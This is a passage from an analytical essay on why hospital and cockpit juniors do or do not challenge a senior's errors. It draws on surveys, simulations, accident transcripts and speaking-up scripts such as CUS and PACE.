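$$P(\text{junior right} \mid \text{they disagree}) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.10}{0.75 \times 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.25} = 0.25$$

A junior who had to choose between the two answers should therefore choose the senior's. But the disagreement is still important, because it raises the chance that the senior is wrong from 10 per cent to 25 per cent. Agreement lowers it to under 4 per cent. Three quarters of the senior's mistakes are among the 300 disagreements.

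If the pair rechecked every disagreement, and the recheck always gave the right answer, they would find one mistake by the senior for every four rechecks and cut the senior's error rate from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent. If the senior simply gave way each time, the error rate would rise to 25 per cent. Believing that the senior is probably right is therefore a good reason not to overrule her, but the junior still has a strong reason to mention the disagreement. The case for asking is stronger when a recheck is quick and safe. Looking again at a potassium result takes seconds, while postponing an operation can itself do harm.

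Assuming that errors are independent overstates how often the junior is right in a disagreement. Residents learn from the seniors they work with and often rely on the same notes, so the two tend to be wrong together. If both were wrong in 60 of the 1,000 cases instead of 25, they would disagree 230 times and the junior would be right in only 40 of them, or 17 per cent. However, the junior's 75 per cent is an average over all kinds of question. A nurse who has just read a potassium of 6.4 on the chart, when the attending seems not to have looked, is at least as reliable as the attending on that point.

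### Challenges that turn out to be mistaken

In this example, three of every four objections would be wrong. Experiments on speaking up provide almost no evidence about mistaken objections, because researchers usually script the senior to be wrong. All seven of the German attendings' departures from good practice were chosen to be indisputable mistakes, so a participant who objected to everything would have received a perfect score.

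A control case would let researchers count how often people challenge a senior's correct orders as well as wrong ones. Some participants would meet the same senior, with the same manner, giving an order that looks odd but is correct, such as an unusually high dose for a reason recorded in the notes. Researchers could also time the delay caused by a challenge and record whether the participant drops the matter after a good explanation. A mistaken refusal to hand over a drug may do much more harm than a mistaken question that takes five seconds to answer.

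An experiment that uses only wrong orders cannot show whether a course has made staff more discerning or mostly more willing to challenge any order. Suppose that 20 of a hospital's 1,000 orders are wrong, and that staff challenge 40 per cent of the wrong orders and 5 per cent of the right ones. They then make 8 justified challenges and 49 mistaken ones. After a course, they challenge 70 per cent of the wrong orders, which gives 14 justified challenges. If they still challenge 5 per cent of the right orders, the number of mistaken challenges stays at 49, and staff have become more discerning. If they now challenge 35 per cent of the right orders, the number of mistaken challenges rises to 343, and staff have mostly become more willing to challenge any order. The experiment would report the same improvement in both cases, from 40 per cent to 70.

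After a simulation in Ontario, researchers interviewed 44 anaesthesia residents about hierarchy and found no account of a forceful challenge that had made things worse. They suspected that residents feared this outcome anyway. There may be no such accounts because harmful challenges are rare, or because residents seldom challenge anyone and so have few to report.

More open disagreement does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Conflict in intensive care units*, Jabaley, Brummell and colleagues (2026) report that meta-analyses find only a weak overall link between disagreement about the task and team performance. The benefits are clearer when the disagreement does not turn personal, and when researchers measure the quality of the particular decision instead of the team's general output.

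### Deciding whether it is worth it

A junior who has seen the error and is fairly sure of it still has to decide whether to say so. We can write the choice as a comparison. The junior speaks if

$$p \times q \times B > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the junior is right, $q$ is the chance of being heard, $B$ is the value the junior puts on preventing the harm, and $c$ is the personal cost of speaking. Suppose a resident puts $p$ at 0.25 and $q$ at 0.4. Speaking then has a 10 per cent chance of preventing the harm, so the resident will speak only if preventing it matters more than ten times as much to them as the unpleasantness. With a senior who usually listens, and a $q$ of 0.8, five times would do.

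The comparison simplifies a model by the organisational researcher Morrison, in which employees weigh whether speaking up will work (perceived efficacy, here $q$) against the possible consequences for themselves (perceived safety, here $c$). Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014), in *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, adapted the model to hospitals after reviewing 26 studies. In Morrison's model people speak up mainly to help their organisation, whereas hospital staff do so mainly to protect a patient. The adapted model therefore also includes how much danger the patient seems to face, which affects $B$, and how clear the clinical situation is, which affects $p$.

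Multiplying $p$, $q$ and $B$ is a simplification, but it shows, as a list of barriers would not, that if any one of them is close to zero, raising the other two achieves little. In practice the terms are also related. A low $p$ tends to raise $c$, because a junior who is probably wrong risks looking incompetent as well as being ignored.

In interviews, several Swiss oncology staff described weighing the risks and benefits of speaking up. They used words such as "trade-off" and "balance", although the interviewers had deliberately avoided those terms.

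#### The value of preventing harm

By far the main reason the Swiss staff gave for speaking up was to protect the patient in front of them. None mentioned protecting future patients. When a colleague's error happened too fast to stop, they seldom raised it afterwards, so the colleague learned nothing from it.

Staff also weigh whether an error is serious enough to mention. One resident would stop a colleague from walking into an isolation room without protective clothing but would not mention a missed hand disinfection. A senior doctor thought that undermining the chief's authority in front of a patient did more harm than one failure to disinfect hands. Staff were much more willing to speak up about drug errors. Schwappach and Gehring (2014) surveyed 1,013 oncology doctors and nurses for *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*. Between 74 and 96 per cent, depending on the details of the scenario,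 said they would speak up to a supervisor who failed to check a prescription.

In a survey of maternity staff by Lyndon and colleagues, which Schwappach and Gehring cite, perceived harm was the strongest single predictor of willingness to speak up. Even so, 12 per cent of those staff were reluctant to speak up about a danger they rated as high. *Exploring Physician-Nurse Relations Through the Lens of Intersectionality*, a review that covers the same survey of 125 clinicians, reports that nurses rated the potential harm higher than physicians did. A nurse and a doctor who see the same lapse may therefore disagree about whether it is worth mentioning, even when rank does not influence either of them.

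Because $B$ is the value the speaker puts on preventing harm, it also depends on whether the speaker feels responsible. In the Ontario simulation, an actor playing a senior anaesthetist told residents to transfuse a Jehovah's Witness who had refused blood. One resident connected the bag to the patient's drip and later maintained that he had not really given the blood, since somebody else had made the decision. Another called himself a guest in the senior's operating room. The researchers also looked at how the five best challengers differed from the five worst. The best seemed more aware of how a challenge would help the patient, while the worst seemed more aware of how it would affect themselves. This is only an impression from ten people, but it fits the comparison well.

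#### The chance of being heard

Several of the Swiss staff had given up correcting colleagues who kept breaking the same safety rule despite repeated reminders. Managers, whose job is to receive concerns, also keep quiet about their own. The Chinese nurse managers described the same sense of futility. One had repeatedly asked for old equipment to be replaced, without success, and now hesitated to ask again for fear of seeming a nuisance.

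Some staff expect their concerns to be heard. In *Saudi radiology trainees' insights on safety and professionalism in the workplace*, about 56 per cent of trainees agreed that raising safety concerns led to meaningful change, and 58 per cent disagreed that raising them was difficult. These are opinions, and the study did not check what trainees did when something went wrong, but they suggest that silence is not universal.

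#### The personal cost

The best survey evidence that rank makes speaking up harder comes from asking the same people about colleagues of different ranks. Martinez, Lehmann and colleagues (2017), in *Speaking up about traditional and professionalism-related patient safety threats*, surveyed interns and residents at six American academic medical centres. One story described a colleague who broke sterile technique while inserting a central line, a tube into a large vein. According to Murphy's *To err is human. To speak up?*, about nine in ten respondents said they would speak up if the colleague were a nurse, an intern or a resident, and about six in ten if it were an attending physician. The lapse was the same in each case, so it cannot explain the difference.

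In the other story, a colleague was texting during a ward round, and only 9 per cent of respondents would say anything to an attending. Perceived danger does not fully explain the gap between the two stories, because it remained among respondents who thought the potential harm was high: 71 per cent of them would speak up about the sterile technique and 20 per cent about the texting. Residents reported a similar pattern in their own experience. More of them had seen unprofessional behaviour than a conventional safety threat (75 per cent against 49), but fewer of those who saw it had spoken up (46 per cent against 71). They also named fear of conflict as a barrier more often for unprofessional behaviour (58 per cent against 42).

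Martinez told Murphy that people may read unprofessional behaviour as deliberate and a sign of character, so pointing it out sounds like an accusation. Anybody can touch a sterile drape by accident, and a colleague can say so without implying much about the person. That would make $c$ higher for texting, which the figures on conflict support. But the person speaking up may also be less likely to be right, since the attending could be texting about a patient. We cannot tell from the survey how much of the gap comes from each.

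How hard it was for the Swiss staff to speak up depended heavily on who else was present. Twenty of the 32 said they avoided exposing a colleague in front of others, and more than a third worried about damaging a patient's trust. Nearly half said it mattered whether they could predict the colleague's reaction. They found it much easier to correct someone they knew well than a surgeon they saw once a year. A familiar colleague with a bad temper may be easier to correct than a stranger, because staff know how that colleague is likely to react.

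The German experiment suggests that what staff avoid is often the conversation and not the correction. When participants saw a problem that they could fix quietly, they did so in 65 per cent of cases and mentioned it in only 35 per cent. A quiet fix protects the patient at almost no personal cost, although the attending does not find out about the mistake. (The patient was still awake and asking questions at this stage, which was another reason for discretion.)

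Staff may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to anger or rank. The Chinese managers described an unwritten rule that whoever raises a problem has to help solve it, so a nurse who points out a hazard may be given extra work. They also said that nurses feared upsetting colleagues of the same rank, who might see this as telling tales. These are managers' accounts of what nurses think, and nurses themselves might have been more critical of their managers.

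*Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation* compared staff at higher and lower levels of the hierarchy and found no significant difference in how often they reported speaking up or holding back. This is consistent with the results of Martinez and colleagues, who varied the rank of the person to be challenged. A senior nurse may be as wary of the head surgeon as a junior nurse is of the senior nurse.

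### How far to trust people's explanations

The explanations vary with how researchers ask for them. Carrillo, Serpa and colleagues (2024), in *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate*, surveyed students and residents in nursing, medicine and psychology, mainly in Colombia, Mexico and Spain. The 771 with clinical experience rated eight possible barriers. Fear of a negative reaction ranked highest, with 39 per cent calling it at least a moderate barrier, compared with 17 per cent for being unsure that the patient was at risk. Fear also ranked highest, at 41 per cent, in *Adaptation and validation of a Korean version of the speaking up about patient safety questionnaire*. In the German study, by contrast, puzzlement and trust were far more common explanations than authority.

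The German participants answered an open question with their attending in the room, and St.Pierre and colleagues accept that this may have made the answers more polite. The trainees answered anonymously, but they chose from a list that already included fear. Questionnaires also leave out unnoticed errors, which makes the later steps look more important than the earlier ones. In the Ontario interviews, a research assistant with no power over the residents asked the questions, and the residents constantly described fear and intimidation. But they had just learned that the exercise was about hierarchy, and many of the questions were about it too.

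More fundamentally, people may work out their reasons afterwards. Schwappach and Gehring point out that someone who failed to speak may later decide that the risk was small, to excuse the silence. If so, a low $B$ would result from keeping quiet rather than cause it, and surveys would still find the two together. The 37 per cent of German participants who could not give a reason may have been more candid than those who gave one.

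*An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* (Lainidi, Kheddache Jendeby and colleagues, 2023) examined 76 quantitative studies with some 122,000 participants. It found that the studies relied heavily on self-reports from a single point in time, used different measures and had no shared theory. Surveys also miss people who do not reply, and only 47 per cent of the residents whom Martinez and colleagues approached replied. It is reasonable to believe that doubt, futility and fear all play a part, but these studies cannot show what share of silence each one causes.

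Silence is not simply a trait of timid people. Over four weeks, 79 per cent of the trainees surveyed by Carrillo and colleagues had shared a safety concern at least once, and 38 per cent had kept silent at least once about a risky situation. These figures add up to 117 per cent, so at least one trainee in six must have done both.

### Why agreement pays

Residents depend on their seniors, which makes any single challenge riskier. In the same survey, 508 of the 771 trainees (66 per cent) believed at least partly that raising safety issues would harm their present or future involvement with their training centre. One Swiss resident said it was not a good idea to challenge supervisors while still in training.

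The Ontario residents described learning this early. One prepared the drugs before his first case, and the senior anaesthetist threw them away and did not speak to him until after lunch. Residents at one hospital kept a secret book on how each senior liked things done. Another resident's father, also an anaesthetist, had advised him to swallow his pride and go along with whatever the seniors said, so he praised each senior's method as clever, then used a different method with the next one. None of these lessons was about patient safety, but a resident who has learned to go along with seniors' preferences may also find it hard to disagree with them about a decision that affects safety, such as a transfusion.

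Residents benefit from agreeing with a supervisor, even a fair one. If the senior doctor in the earlier illustration is the supervisor and always gives an opinion first, a resident who repeats it is right 900 times in 1,000, while one who gives an honest opinion is right 750 times. A supervisor who marks for accuracy will therefore prefer the resident who repeats, even though that resident reveals none of the supervisor's 100 mistakes and the honest one disagrees with 75 of them. If the supervisor has no answer sheet and marks by his or her own opinion, the resident who repeats it scores 1,000 and the honest one scores 700.

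Experience on the ward does little to teach residents to speak up. Since seniors are usually right, a resident who keeps quiet usually sees no harm come of it. A resident who challenges a senior may get an irritated reply within seconds, but won't see the harm that the challenge prevented. Residents could therefore speak up less and less, even if each decision to stay quiet is reasonable given what they have seen.

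The surveys and interviews record a belief among trainees that seniors mark down residents who challenge them. None compared the assessments of residents who spoke up with those of residents who did not, so they do not show whether the belief is true. The belief is enough to keep people quiet, but if it is mistaken, seniors could correct it fairly easily. Three of the Swiss doctors thought instead that raising a concern showed how seriously they took the job.

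Doctors do not usually assess nurses, so nurses offer a partial test of whether being assessed keeps staff from speaking up. Some of the Swiss nurses said they found doctors easier to challenge because the doctors were not their line managers. Others found it harder to challenge someone from another profession, especially a high-ranking doctor. Not being assessed by the person they challenge seems to help some staff speak up, but the rest of the authority gradient remains.

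## How concerns are worded: hints, questions and scripts

Staff who decide to raise an error often do it indirectly, by mentioning a fact or asking a question. The senior clinician may hear this without realising that it is an objection.

The same thing happens in cockpits. On 13 January 1982 an Air Florida jet waited 45 minutes for clearance after de-icing, took off from Washington with snow and ice on it, and crashed into the Potomac River. Fischer quotes the cockpit recording in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, a report to NASA on how pilots correct each other. While the aircraft waited, the first officer (the second-in-command) pointed out icicles, said de-icing gave a false feeling of security, and proposed another check. The captain answered that they would be leaving in a minute. During the take-off run the first officer said of an engine reading, "That don't seem right, does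 it?" The captain said it was. The first officer disagreed, paused for seven seconds, and said maybe it was right.

Fischer and her co-author Judith Orasanu suggest two reasons why hints fail. The listener has to work out what a hint means and may hear only a passing remark about the weather, or may mistake politeness for indecision. Both reasons fit the remark about icicles. They are a weaker explanation for what happened to the proposal to check again, because its meaning was plain and the captain still put off the check. Clearer wording helps when the listener has missed the point, but it may do little when the listener has understood and isn't persuaded.

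### From hint to command

Fischer and Orasanu sorted pilots' requests to each other into six kinds. The table lists their cockpit examples and adds illustrative clinical ones about a woman with asthma who is bleeding heavily after giving birth. The obstetrician has asked for Hemabate, a drug that makes the womb contract but can bring on a severe asthma attack. Misoprostol also makes the womb contract and is safer for her.

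| Wording | Cockpit: a storm ahead | Delivery room: the wrong drug |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | "She has asthma." |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | "I think misoprostol would be safer." |
| Question | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | "What would you like instead of Hemabate?" |
| Suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | "Let's use misoprostol instead." |
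| Statement of what the team needs to do | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | "I think we need to switch to misoprostol now." |
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | "Stop the Hemabate and give misoprostol." |

A speaker can also state their own next step ("I'm getting the misoprostol") or ask permission to take it ("Do you want me to get the misoprostol?").

Whether the hint works depends on why the obstetrician made the mistake. If she forgot the asthma, the hint reminds her and may be all she needs. If she doesn't know that Hemabate is dangerous in asthma, it doesn't help her. She may not even take it as an objection, because nurses mention asthma for many other reasons, whereas nobody says "Stop the Hemabate" as routine information. Suppose nurses say "She has asthma" as routine information nine times for every time they mean it as an objection. An obstetrician who takes it as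 an objection would then be right only one time in ten.

Directness combines how clearly the speaker says what should happen with how hard the speaker presses for it. "Let's use misoprostol instead" is as clear as a command to use it but puts less pressure on the obstetrician.

### How pilots correct each other

Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, gave 157 American airline pilots written descriptions of eight incidents in which the other pilot, who was flying, had made a mistake, and asked them to write down exactly what they would say. Captains mostly wrote commands, while first officers mostly wrote hints.

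Both ranks became more direct when the danger was greater. Commands rose from 47 to 63 per cent of captains' requests. First officers' commands, suggestions and statements of what the crew needed to do together rose from 24 to 47 per cent of their requests, so just over half were still indirect in the riskiest incidents. First officers were also more indirect about a dangerous mistake if it was embarrassing for the captain, such as flying through an assigned altitude, than if it was a minor oversight. But these were first attempts, and some first officers might have become firmer if the captain had ignored them.

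The researchers repeated the study with 376 pilots from three European countries and found the same pattern, but with a smaller gap between the ranks. They had expected a larger gap because European pilots had described more hierarchical crews in attitude surveys. People's general descriptions of hierarchy may therefore be a poor guide to how they would word a correction. In a smaller study, American women pilots chose much the same wordings as men of their rank. The employer may matter more. *Cultural Variability in Crew Communication*, Fischer's earlier analysis of the American responses, found that first officers at one airline used commands in 4.5 per cent of their requests, compared with 13 and 15 per cent at the other two.

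Fischer and Orasanu then asked 63 pilots to imagine that they had just made each mistake, and to rate how well different wordings would get them to correct it. Captains rated hints, preferences and statements of what the crew needed to do above commands when they came from first officers. First officers also preferred captains to say "we need to" rather than give a command. Direct wordings did better in the riskier incidents, but even there pilots rated "we need to" above a command. Adding a reason raised a wording's rating without making it seem less direct.

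These ratings probably overstate how well hints work. The top score was for wording "highly appropriate to the problem while maintaining a positive crew climate", so a command that worked but caused offence would have scored badly. The raters had also just read a description of the mistake, so they could understand a remark about the radar that a captain who had overlooked the storm might not. The ratings are better evidence of which corrections pilots would accept than of which ones they would notice.

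### Indirect speech in hospitals

For *Young surgeons on speaking up* (2016), Sur, Schindler and colleagues interviewed 18 surgical residents about how they handled doubts over a supervisor's decision. Most said they raised the concern as a question, and some said they stated it directly. The residents felt torn between the supervisor's right to decide and their own duty to the patient. A question partly satisfies both, since it raises the problem but leaves the decision to the supervisor. But residents also ask questions all day to learn, so a supervisor may answer the question without reconsidering the plan.

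The eight obstetric residents in *Facing hierarchy* faced a supervisor who would not act on an abnormal fetal heart tracing. The researchers identified three strategies in their accounts:

- Messaging: the resident reports the tracing and leaves the supervisor to decide what it means.
- Interpretive: the resident chooses and stresses facts to lead the supervisor towards a caesarean section, without openly disagreeing.
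- Advocative: the resident presses openly for the operation, sometimes with the support of a nurse or a second specialist.

The strategies differ in the speaker's intent, which a listener may not be able to tell from the words. "The heart rate is still down" could be a report or an attempt to persuade. One resident described trying to convey urgency while avoiding phrases as explicit as "this baby might die".

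Some residents who had only reported the tracing felt that they had done their duty and that the responsibility was now the supervisor's. Another, whose attempt to persuade had failed, reasoned afterwards that a short delay would probably have made no difference. A hint can therefore leave the speaker feeling relieved of responsibility even if the listener misses the concern. We can't infer from the study how common each strategy is, because it covered eight residents from one programme, who were interviewed weeks after a group discussion of the exercise. Nor can we infer which strategy works best, because the supervisor was instructed to take no action.

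For *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* (2024), Taryn Taylor and colleagues ran the same simulated birth 13 times with 39 participants: 13 obstetricians, 11 residents, eight nurses, five midwives and two family doctors. Each obstetrician had secretly agreed to make five errors. An earlier paper on the same simulations, *Maybe I'm not that approachable* (Pack, Columbus and colleagues, 2022), lists them: arriving late to an urgent call, misjudging the baby's position, skipping safety steps before a forceps delivery, ordering Hemabate for a patient with asthma, and leaving during the crisis to see someone else.

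The other participants rarely challenged the errors directly, and either went along with them or responded indirectly. In interviews, staff described indirect responses such as admitting to feeling uncomfortable, asking a question as if for their own learning, or stating a fact without comment. A nurse might say nothing and get the pack for a caesarean ready.

The main reason they gave was that the patient was awake. They thought an open disagreement would frighten her and make the team look incompetent. One resident compared a direct challenge to swearing at one's parents, and another could imagine making one only if the patient might otherwise die. The obstetricians said they preferred hints too. One believed that good charge nurses teach new staff to hint, for example by suggesting that a nurse ask whether the doctor wants the haemorrhage kit.

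Concern for the patient may be only part of the explanation. Taylor and colleagues noticed that participants spoke of her mostly as an audience and rarely as someone in danger. Protecting her confidence in the team also spared staff an argument with a senior colleague.

### Scripts for a firmer challenge

Trainers have developed scripts so that staff do not have to work out how to word a challenge under pressure. The four below are the best known, and all can be applied to the order for Hemabate.

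CUS takes its name from the key words of its three steps. The nurse begins, "I'm concerned about the Hemabate, because she has asthma." If the obstetrician carries on, the nurse says, "I'm uncomfortable giving it", and then, "This is a safety issue. We need to stop." The fixed wording is meant to keep the listener from mistaking politeness for indecision, and it can work if everyone on the ward knows it and nobody uses it for trivial matters. Taylor and colleagues, however, class an admission of discomfort as an indirect challenge. An obstetrician who hasn't learned CUS may hear "I'm uncomfortable" as a vague remark rather than a formal warning.

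The two-challenge rule guards against giving up after one attempt. A nurse told to give Hemabate might first ask the obstetrician, "Did you know she has asthma?" If the obstetrician ignores or dismisses the question, the nurse tries again: "She has asthma, and Hemabate could stop her breathing." If there is no adequate answer, the nurse refuses to give the drug or calls another senior doctor. The rule has another purpose in a cockpit, where a captain who fails to answer twice may be ill and the first officer can take the controls. A nurse can rarely take over an operation, so the hospital version depends on refusing or getting help. The second attempt needs to be firmer than the first, because a junior can keep asking questions without making a demand, as some of Violato's students did.

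Advocacy with inquiry scores 5 on the advocacy-inquiry scale. The nurse says, "You've asked for Hemabate, and her notes say she has asthma. I'm worried about an attack. How do you see it?" A question alone would hide the nurse's opinion, while a flat assertion wouldn't invite the obstetrician to share facts the nurse may not have, such as that the entry in the notes is a mistake. The script therefore suits juniors, who will sometimes be wrong. Pilots gave higher ratings to requests with reasons, which is modest evidence in the script's favour. Its drawback is that it takes longer to say.

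The probe-alert-challenge-emergency sequence, or PACE, has four steps. If an obstetrician wants to give Hemabate to a patient with asthma, a nurse can probe ("Did you see that she has asthma?"), then alert ("Hemabate could bring on an attack"), then challenge ("Please don't give it until we've sorted this out"). In the emergency step, the nurse acts ("Stop. I'm calling the second obstetrician"). The sequence lets staff start politely and become more direct. When a patient's oxygen level is falling, there may be no time for all four steps, and staff may have to start with a challenge.

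The first step of PACE is close to a hint, so clinicians can use a script and still speak indirectly. *Facing hierarchy* notes that courses teaching such tools have had mixed results.

### Is indirect speech a defect?

Many safety specialists treat indirect speech as a fault that training should correct. After a 2009 crash in which a first officer did not press the captain to abandon an approach, the US National Transportation Safety Board called for training to help first officers be assertive and captains support that assertiveness, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Taylor and colleagues argue that hinting can be a skilled way to protect the patient's trust and the working relationship. They would still train juniors to challenge directly in acute situations, but they also want seniors to learn to recognise the hints that staff already give.

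The best evidence against hints comes from real cockpits. In *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986) analysed the transcripts of eight accidents, including the Air Florida crash, and rated how softly crew members worded what they said. Among 62 suggestions for action, those the captain did not accept were worded more softly on average than those he accepted. New topics were also more likely to lapse when the speaker raised them softly.

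This does not prove that firmer wording would have changed the captains' minds. A first officer who is unsure of a suggestion will tend to word it softly, and the captain may reject it because it is poor. Crew members may also word suggestions softly because the captain is overbearing, and such a captain may ignore suggestions however they are worded. Goguen and colleagues recommended experiments to test whether training in directness improves a crew's performance.

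Voicing a concern does not guarantee safety. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) examined transcripts from 172 accidents and found that the crew had spoken up in all but two. These transcripts cannot show how often speaking up works, because they exclude flights on which a warning prevented an accident. Suppose that 1,000 flights meet a serious hazard, and that crews speak up on 998 of them and thereby prevent 828 accidents. If the other 170 flights and the two with silent crews all have accidents, the counts will match those in the study, even though speaking up prevented an accident on 83 per cent of the flights where it occurred.

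In Taylor's simulations, the obstetricians knew they were making serious errors and expected their teams to object, yet they recognised many of the hints only in the discussion afterwards. Pack and colleagues quote one of them as saying, "Nobody from the team questioned the ridiculousness that I was doing." A tired doctor who believes that all is well would probably miss hints more often than these obstetricians, who were waiting for an objection.

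However, participants explained their remarks after learning that the errors were deliberate, so some may have reinterpreted a neutral comment as a challenge. The simulation also could not fairly test hints that work as reminders, because the obstetrician ordered Hemabate on purpose. An obstetrician who had forgotten the patient's asthma might change the order at once, without noticing that anybody had challenged her. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether hints are more effective than direct challenges.

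A better test would reverse the usual roles and make the junior the confederate. The senior would treat an actor playing a patient whose asthma was easy to overlook, and the researchers would randomly assign the junior to hint, suggest another drug or follow a script. They could then count how many seniors changed the order and ask the actor how alarming the exchange had been.

Until those results exist, a clear suggestion with a reason looks like the best opening in front of an awake patient. Participants in Taylor's study mostly objected to wordings that expressed a judgement, such as telling a colleague "you're wrong". "With her asthma, let's use misoprostol" names the drug and gives the reason without judging the obstetrician. Pilots also rated similar wordings highly. But the Air Florida captain put off a suggestion of this kind, so staff need a firmer second step ready.

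One advantage of teaching seniors to notice hints is that a single attentive senior helps every junior on the team. But one of the obstetricians pointed out that a distracted or very tired doctor may miss a hint and is also more likely to make errors. Pandolfo (2025), in *Safety listening*, analysed 412 incidents and found that good responses to safety concerns helped teams regain an accurate picture of the situation, which made the incidents less severe. This is a good reason to train seniors to respond to the concerns they hear, but it doesn't show whether training can help them catch the hints they now miss.

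## How the senior clinician's behaviour changes what juniors say

Delaloye's experiment did not settle whether a senior doctor's commanding manner makes teams comply. In three other simulations, researchers scripted the senior's conduct or the team's climate and randomly assigned trainees to different versions. The version made a very large difference in one simulation and no significant difference in the other two.

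### Inviting questions before a mistake

*Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (Salazar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with 55 medical students. The students first learned on a keyhole surgery simulator to burn tissue before cutting it, because burning seals the blood vessels and cutting first can make the patient bleed. Each student then helped a senior surgeon remove a fallopian tube from a simulated patient. With 28 students, the surgeon followed an encouraging script that included the line "Your opinion is important." With the other 27, he said things like "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The operation was otherwise the same, and at one point he told each student to cut without burning.

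Students counted as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 spoke up (82 per cent), compared with 8 of 27 (30 per cent) in the discouraged group. With groups this small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 27 to 70 percentage points, but even 27 points would be a large effect from a few sentences. The students had only just learned the rule, so most probably recognised the mistake. The script therefore seems to have affected whether they decided to object rather than whether they noticed.

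Salazar and colleagues concluded that a discouraging environment makes trainees speak up less. But every student worked with a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged questions, so the difference between the two groups could equally come from the encouragement. If 75 per cent of students would question a neutral surgeon, encouragement would add only 7 points, bringing the figure to 82 per cent, and hospitals should concentrate on stopping surgeons from silencing people. If only 35 per cent would, encouragement would add 47 points, and ordinary surgeons who don't discourage questions would have much to gain from inviting them.

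Besides setting a mood, the discouraging script included an explicit instruction not to ask questions, so students who kept quiet were obeying two instructions.

### Flatter teams and friendlier consultants

Sydor, Bould and Naik ran the Ontario simulation of an unwanted blood transfusion (*Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, 2013). They assigned 49 anaesthesia residents from two universities to work with either a strictly hierarchical team or a flatter one. Actors played the consultant anaesthetist, a surgeon and two nurses. The residents believed the consultant had just joined their university and would work with them in their next rotation, which gave them a reason for caution that most simulations lack.

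The flatter team made no significant difference to the median advocacy-inquiry scores. More than half of the residents in each group checked the blood and gave it, although they knew that the patient had refused it. Even the second-year residents typically asked a question or made a single statement before letting the matter drop, and final-year residents typically challenged the order effectively. AHRQ PSNet's summary, which states that most trainees did not question the order, is therefore a little too bleak.

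In interviews afterwards, most residents said they would have behaved the same way with a real patient. Some insisted they would keep avoiding conflict with their consultants, even though the researchers had just taught them how to challenge one.

Friedman and colleagues put 34 trainees through a simulated airway emergency with a consultant who acted either strict and excluding or open and inclusive. Each trainee had four chances to challenge a clearly wrong decision by the consultant. The median best score for a challenge was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one (p = 0.06). At least one trainee never said anything to the strict consultant, whereas the lowest best score with the open one was 2.5.

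A p-value of 0.06 is weak evidence that the consultant's manner matters, but it doesn't show that manner makes no difference. The gain would be modest even if it were real. With the open consultant, the typical trainee still scored below 4, the score for pressing the point, while the patient was running out of oxygen.

### Why the results may differ

| | Salazar and colleagues | Sydor and colleagues | Friedman and colleagues |
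|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 55 medical students | 49 anaesthesia residents | 34 anaesthesia trainees |
| **What varied** | Surgeon's explicit lines about speaking | Behaviour of the whole team | Consultant's general manner |
| **The error** | One instruction to cut without burning | Order to transfuse against the patient's wishes, in a crisis | Several wrong decisions in an airway crisis |
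| **Outcome** | Yes or no | Graded score | Graded score |
| **Result** | 82% v 30% | No significant difference | 3.0 v 3.5, p = 0.06 |

Sample size is the easiest explanation to check. The two experiments with residents could easily have missed a moderate effect, but probably not one as large as Salazar's. If 82 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other had objected, an experiment with 17 people in each group would have found a significant difference at least eight times in ten. So the effect of the climate on residents was probably smaller than the effect of the surgeon's script on students.

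The apparent size of the effect may depend partly on how researchers score speaking up. In Friedman's results, if the threshold is a score of 3, about three quarters of the trainees spoke up with the open consultant, and between half and three quarters with the strict one. If the threshold is 5, most trainees in both groups fail. A friendly manner might get more people to ask a question without getting many more to insist, so a study that counted questions would find a larger effect than one that counted only insistence.

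The students and residents also differed in what they stood to lose. A medical student helping at a simulated operation may never meet the surgeon again, so a sentence of encouragement may be enough to get them to speak up. A resident has had years to learn which consultants mean it when they say they welcome questions. But experience doesn't simply make people timid, since Sydor's final-year residents challenged better than the second-years. They presumably knew more medicine and had less training left to put at risk.

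A crisis leaves less time to think, and the trainee in Friedman's scenario had to interrupt someone else, whereas Salazar's students could prevent the mistake by not cutting. This may help explain Friedman's result, but it is a weaker explanation of Sydor's, because a resident asked to hang the blood could also have declined.

The most practically useful explanation is that an explicit invitation works better than a pleasant manner. A student who hears "Your opinion is important" doesn't have to guess from a smile what the surgeon wants. In *We can do it!*, Weiss, Kolbe and colleagues (2018) studied this distinction in teams of doctors and nurses, separating implicit inclusive language, such as "we" and "us", from explicit invitations and words of appreciation. According to *I like what you are saying, but only if i feel safe*, a later study that discusses this research, nurses needed more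 affirmation than physicians that the leader valued their voice. If so, when a consultant relies on saying "we", residents may feel invited to speak but nurses may not.

*Leadership and member voice in action teams* (2018), which covers 105 episodes of surgical teamwork, reports a similar pattern in real operations. Team members spoke up more when the leader directed the work, both while preparing and while operating, and when the leader coached them. Support from the leader did not help at either stage, and in teams whose members knew each other well it was associated with less speaking up during preparation. The researchers found this surprising. One possible explanation is that people speak up when they know what the leader is trying to do and what is wanted from them, and a leader can be warm without making either clear.

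The wording of an invitation may matter too. *Microanalysis of video from the operating room* describes recordings of gallbladder operations in which some surgeons asked their assistant "Are you happy?" before they clipped and cut the duct, and others asked "What do you think?" An assistant can answer the first question with a nod, but the second is harder to answer without looking at the anatomy and forming an opinion.

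None of the three experiments tested these explanations. Sydor's comparison between years of training bears on experience, but nobody can assign residents to a year at random. A better experiment would put students and residents through the same operation and randomly assign each of them a surgeon who invited questions, was merely pleasant, was neutral or discouraged questions. It would score every reply on the graded scale and record whether the error went ahead.

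### The senior's gender

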